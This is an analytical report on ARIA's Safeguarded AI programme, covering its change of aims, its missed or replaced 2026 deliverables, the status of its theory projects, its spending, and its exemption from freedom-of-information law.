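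Dalrymple's own research interests had moved further. He once called himself "the most formal-verification of the formal-verification guys", but *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 interview by The Cognitive Revolution, describes his turn to an approach based on moral realism, the view that some moral claims are objectively true. In *Dialogue*, a discussion of whether goodness is a natural concept, he says that AI systems seem to learn human concepts, including moral ones, as they become capable. He thinks this makes alignment much easier than he had believed.

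This helps explain why he might care less about an agreement to restrain AI. It doesn't show that his change of mind caused the new plan, which ARIA attributes to the pace of AI progress. In her thesis, Ammann is also more cautious than he is. She lists as an open question whether frontier models will remain "reasonably steerable through 2030".

Between June and August 2026, ARIA also moved the programme from the "Mathematics for Safe AI" opportunity space to "Trust Everything, Everywhere", which also includes a programme called Scaling Trust. The move looks mainly administrative, because the £59m total and the one-sentence description of the aim stayed the same. However, the new space suits Ammann's interest in proofs that outsiders can trust.

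### Adaptation, or aims that became harder to fail

On a charitable reading, ARIA learned something and acted on it. It acknowledged that a hypothesis had turned out to be false, which few funders do, and stopped work that no longer made sense under its new view. It uses short terms and active management so that it can make such decisions. It would have been worse to keep funding demonstrations meant to support an agreement that the programme's leaders no longer expected.

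The consensus aim that ARIA dropped had no clear test, because Dalrymple never defined whose agreement would count as a consensus or how to measure it. Some of the new work can fail publicly, for example if attackers break into a system that a team has verified.

A less charitable reading is that each revision removed a way the programme could fail. The 2024 plan required safeguarded systems to beat uncertified rivals and go into production use. The 2026 thesis requires credible proof points on consequential systems, and ARIA will largely decide what is credible and consequential. The greatest benefits may come after 2027, and a disappointing result then could be taken to mean that the ecosystem needs more time.

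Both readings are partly right, but about different changes. The case for dropping the consensus aim is strong, and the move towards resilience is sensible now that powerful AI is widely available. But these reasons don't explain why the new aims lack numbers and dates. Rapid AI progress makes two-year forecasts unreliable, but ARIA could still set targets six months ahead and revise them in public. It could start with a date for the language definition, a target for the cost of verifying each line of code, and a minimum number of outside organisations using the toolkit by the end of 2027.

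## What has been reported against each milestone

Three of the programme's five dated deliverables were due by early December 2026, and ARIA has not reported meeting any of them. ARIA cancelled the organisation that was supposed to deliver one and replaced another with the cybersecurity projects. It is unclear whether the third, the specification of the common language, exists.

| Due | Deliverable | Verdict | Latest public evidence |
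|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | The machine-learning organisation approves the platform's requirements | Cancelled | ARIA stopped choosing that organisation in November 2025 |
| July 2026 | ARIA narrows the applications work to two to four areas | Replaced | ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects by October 2026 |
| September 2026 | The theory teams hand over the language specification | No public evidence | ARIA still called it an "intended output" on 24 September 2026 |
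| August/September 2027 | The platform and interface teams finish their software and hand over its maintenance | Not yet due | ARIA said in spring 2026 that the tooling contracts were unchanged |
| End of 2027 | The applications teams deliver products or pilot deployments | Not yet due | ARIA was still inviting cybersecurity proposals on 3 December 2026 |

"No public evidence" describes what ARIA has disclosed, and it fits a specification that is finished, late or abandoned.

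The May 2026 deliverable was approval of the requirements, and nobody was left to give it after ARIA (2025) announced that it had stopped the machine-learning selection. The requirements probably exist, because ARIA planned to judge the platform teams on them at the 12-month review around June 2026, and it said that spring that the tooling teams' objectives hadn't changed. But its programme pages include neither the requirements nor the result of the review, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone checked the requirements on the users' behalf.

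The July deliverable is best described as "replaced", because the applications work continued in another form. ARIA said it had "repurposed" that part of the programme, and it opened the cybersecurity call on 20 May, two months before the choice of areas was due. But choosing areas would have required ARIA to compare the industrial pilots, and would have shown the public which ones it thought had done best. ARIA's offer to consider extensions for teams with "exceptional progress" could have given a partial ranking, but its October programme page doesn't show which teams received them.

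The 2027 software deliverable can't be met exactly as written, because the organisation that was to maintain the code doesn't exist. The software could still arrive on time, but if the programmers didn't have the language specification by early December 2026, they have less than ten months left to implement it instead of the planned 11 or 12.

ARIA could also still meet the last deliverable, though probably in a different field. In October 2026, it said it would demonstrate its tools in "one or several" critical domains, such as secure software, grid balancing, supply chains and clinical trials. One piece of verified software in real use would satisfy that wording.

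### The missing language specification

The September 2026 specification matters most because the platform teams need it to finish their work. The evidence that the specification is missing is weaker than it looks.

On 24 September, ARIA's page on funded projects still described the "dissertation-length definition" as something the theory teams would produce. This doesn't show that the document was late, because it wasn't due until the end of that month. ARIA had also used the same sentence in June, and it doesn't always update such text. On 3 December, for example, ARIA still promised on its funding page to announce the winning cybersecurity teams "in the coming months", although it had stated on the main programme page seven weeks earlier that it was funding eight projects. The funding page also still included the statement that ARIA "will award £18m" for machine learning, just below a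 notice that it had cancelled the work.

ARIA's October programme page and December funding page are more informative because they date from after the deadline. Neither mentions a finished specification or names a lead author. How much this silence shows depends on how likely ARIA would be to announce the document. Suppose there was an even chance that the theorists would finish on time, and that ARIA would mention a finished specification on one of those pages half the time. The silence would then lower the chance that it was finished to:

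(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 33%

If ARIA would have mentioned it only one time in ten, the chance would still be about 47%.

ARIA had no obligation to announce the specification. In the timetable, Dalrymple asked the theory teams only to hand it to the platform and interface teams, so they could have met the deadline by sending those teams a file.

There are still good reasons to expect ARIA to publish the language eventually. In the May 2026 thesis, Ammann wrote that the tooling work is open-source or permissively licensed by default, and she hopes outside researchers and companies will build on it, which they can't do until they have seen the language. If ARIA still hasn't published anything by the middle of 2027, that will be a much stronger sign of trouble than two months without publication.

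The thesis also shows that ARIA hadn't dropped the document by May. Ammann wrote that the programme aims to deliver a "reference definition" of the languages, but she gave no date.

It's also unclear who is writing the definition. The best public clue is Baez's account of the four people, including Amar Hadzihasanovic, who were expected to build the "categorical core" in software. If that is right, part of the definition may be working code instead of a long document. This would suit the programmers, but code alone is a poor substitute for a specification, because if two programs interpret a model differently, somebody needs a definition to decide which one has the bug.

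### Which theory projects are still running

The second phase of theory work almost certainly went ahead. ARIA had planned to run it from September 2025 to September 2026, and on 8 August 2026, 11 months after the first phase was due to end, it listed 15 of its 22 theory projects as active. The University of Oxford also gives September 2026 as the end date for Sam Staton's project. If ARIA spent its estimated £1.9m on these 15 projects, they received an average of about £127,000 each.

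The table groups all 22 projects roughly by subject.

| Subject | Active in August 2026 | Closed by August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| World models and how to combine them | Capucci; Corfield; Gambino; Hadzihasanovic; Kavvos; Myers; Rosas | Kammar; Master and Mihejevs |
| Probability and its logic | Bonchi; Rajani and Orchard; Sobocinski; Staton | Zanasi |
| Verification and certificates | Abate; Calinescu; Giacobbe; Komendantskaya and Atkey | Gogioso; Silva; Yoshida |
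| Learning theory for AI safety | none | Kosoy |

The most surprising closure is Ohad Kammar's project at Edinburgh on the "core representation" for safeguarded AI, because its title sounds closest to the common language. ARIA had already listed it as closed by early November 2025, almost a year before the specification was due.

ARIA gives no reason for any of the closures, so this is not evidence that the language ran into difficulties. A closed project may have completed everything it promised, its leaders may not have wanted more funding, ARIA may have turned down a request for more, or its researchers may have joined another team. The active label shows only that ARIA hasn't closed a project, not how good the work is.

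ARIA still has seven active projects on world models and how to combine them. Two belong to Capucci and Myers, whose April 2026 paper on combining safety proofs is the clearest recent advance towards the language.

### The reports that stay inside ARIA

ARIA has more information about progress than the public does. Every team sends it a quarterly report, and ARIA planned to survey the programme's Creators twice a year about one another's work. Neither the reports nor the survey results appear on its programme pages or in its latest annual report.

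According to the annual report, ARIA responded to 96% of quarterly reports across all its programmes within 30 working days. This suggests that ARIA reads them, but the figure measures how quickly it replies, not what the teams achieved. ARIA also uses the quarterly reports to estimate costs that teams have run up but not yet claimed, so the reports affect its published accounts even though the public can't read them.

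A review of the board's effectiveness led ARIA to give its board fuller information on the "value-generating milestones" of each programme. ARIA has also introduced annual programme reviews, which it lists as a safeguard against a newly added strategic risk, "portfolio management too passive". Both changes are good signs about how ARIA runs itself, and they mean that it could publish a short list of milestones for each programme with little extra work.

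The annual report says very little about Safeguarded AI and mentions the change of direction in one sentence. It describes only new opportunity spaces and those in which ARIA expanded its work, so "Mathematics for Safe AI", the programme's home at the time, has no entry. ARIA's three objectives for the year were to launch new programmes, set up ways to manage them, and run its operations well, none of which required research results.

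According to its accounts, ARIA spent £2.3m on "Mathematics for Safe AI" in the year to March 2025 and £14.6m in the following year. Even if all £16.9m went to Safeguarded AI, that is only about 29% of the £59m, halfway through the programme's 42 months. To spend the rest by the end of 2027, ARIA would need to average about £2m a month, up from £1.2m in the most recent year.

Some of this lag was planned, because the largest award wasn't due to start until around the beginning of 2026. ARIA then cancelled that award. ARIA also says it doesn't try to spend its full allowance. The sixfold increase shows that the funded work was well under way, but not whether its results are usable.

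Two auditors checked ARIA during the year, but neither assessed the research. The Comptroller and Auditor General, who heads the National Audit Office, approved the accounts and confirmed that ARIA spent its money on the purposes Parliament intended. Forvis Mazars, ARIA's internal auditor, gave its "core programme monitoring controls" the highest of four ratings and asked for one low-priority improvement. This is fairly good evidence that ARIA monitors its programmes systematically, but it does not show whether they have met technical goals, such as a language that can describe a power grid.

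The public cannot find out whether the theorists have delivered their specification. ARIA is more open about its purchasing, and its quarterly list of planned purchases includes £35,000 for software that transcribes meetings (ARIA, 2026).

### The exemption from freedom-of-information law

The Freedom of Information Act does not cover ARIA, so the public cannot use it to settle the question by requesting the document or the date of the handover, as they could with most public bodies.

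ARIA's exemption from the Freedom of Information Act is unusual because the Act normally exempts certain kinds of information rather than entire organisations, as mySociety's *Freedom of Information is good, and stops bad things happening* (2022) explains. The few other bodies it explicitly excluded included the Queen and MI5. Democracy for Sale, a group of campaigning journalists, traces the exemption to Dominic Cummings, Boris Johnson's chief adviser, who wanted the agency to have "extreme freedom".

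Ministers argued that information requests would burden a small agency that had to move quickly. ARIA is small, with 86 staff in March 2026. A better argument is that a researcher may be less willing to write "our main idea doesn't work" if a rival or a journalist can request the report the next week. ARIA needs teams to admit problems as soon as they appear because it wants to stop failing projects early.

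The Campaign for Freedom of Information replied that the Freedom of Information Act already protects commercial secrets and research interests, according to the civil-liberties group Statewatch. Peers noted in a debate that the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces the Act, also wanted it to cover ARIA (News Media Association, *Peers Voice Accountability Concerns Over ARIA FOI Exemption*). DARPA has to answer requests under the equivalent American law and still funds risky research.

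The government also tried to withhold the evidence behind its decision to exempt ARIA. After a request by openDemocracy, the Information Commissioner ruled that the government wasn't entitled to, according to The Data Brief's *Looking Behind the Curtain* (2022). Once the government released the material, openDemocracy's *Revealed* (2022) quoted experts who said it confirmed "how weak the government's case is". openDemocracy was a party to the dispute, so its choice of experts may not have been neutral.

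The critics have the stronger case. The need for candour is a good reason to keep a team's progress reports private while it is still working, but not to withhold the date on which one group of researchers gave a document to another. ARIA could also volunteer that date, since the exemption doesn't require secrecy.

There are two other legal routes besides asking DSIT for information it holds. ARIA still has to answer requests under the Environmental Information Regulations. In October 2025, somebody asked for proof that it was meeting its legal duty on biodiversity, and four weeks later ARIA replied with its annual report (ARIA, *Environmental Information Regulations 2004 (“EIR”) Request*, 2025). But ARIA doesn't always accept that a request falls under these rules, and Prospect's *Uncovering the secrets of ARIA* (2025) accused it of claiming that environmental information was not "environmental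 information". The regulations might help someone asking about an energy pilot, but a definition of a modelling language is well outside their scope.

The other route is to ask British universities for the reports they sent to ARIA. Freedom-of-information law covers these universities, and 13 of the 22 theory projects involve at least one, though a university might refuse some requests to protect research or commercial interests. This route doesn't cover several of the people whose work seems closest to the common language. Myers works at Topos Research UK, ARIA lists Capucci as an independent researcher, and Hadzihasanovic is in Estonia.

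### What each kind of source can establish

ARIA's announcements are the best evidence of its decisions, because it knows which projects it funded and cancelled and had no obvious reason to invent an embarrassing change of plan. Its descriptions of successful work deserve more caution because it chose and paid for that work. For example, ARIA writes that HASH's pharmaceutical project "identified and validated" the most promising uses of safeguarded AI in drug supply chains, but doesn't explain on its programme page what the validation involved or how the results compared with current practice.

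Papers by the funded teams are stronger evidence on technical questions, because any competent reader can check a proof, whoever funded it. But teams choose which results to publish, and papers about failed approaches are rare. The papers could also all be correct without their results fitting together in one language.

Software companies' posts fall in between. HASH and Ink & Switch know their tools better than anyone, but they are describing their own products. Once the code is public, other people can install it, build a model and see what breaks, so readers need to rely much less on what the companies say.

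Outsiders have less reason to flatter the programme, but they also know less about it. Baez's account of the narrower technical plan is valuable because he had declined to join, but it is secondhand. Wang's paper is modest evidence of the programme's influence but doesn't cover its deadlines. Critics of guaranteed safe AI mostly question whether the method could ever work on people and institutions. They may well be right, but their arguments don't show whether a team delivered its output in September 2026.

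ARIA pays the cybersecurity attackers, so they aren't fully independent, but a successful break-in is hard to dismiss. By early December, ARIA's programme and funding pages had given no results from the first round of attacks, which should have ended in late October. They also named no winners from the next round of applications, although Innovate UK Business Connect had told applicants to expect decisions by 30 November. A delay of a few days or weeks in publishing either would be normal.

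The most convincing test of the language would come from programmers who didn't help write it. ARIA could give the specification to two teams and ask each to build a checker independently. If the two checkers accepted and rejected the same models and proofs, the specification would probably be complete and clear enough to use. If they disagreed, the theorists would know which passages to fix. The teams could publish the results without disclosing any quarterly reports.
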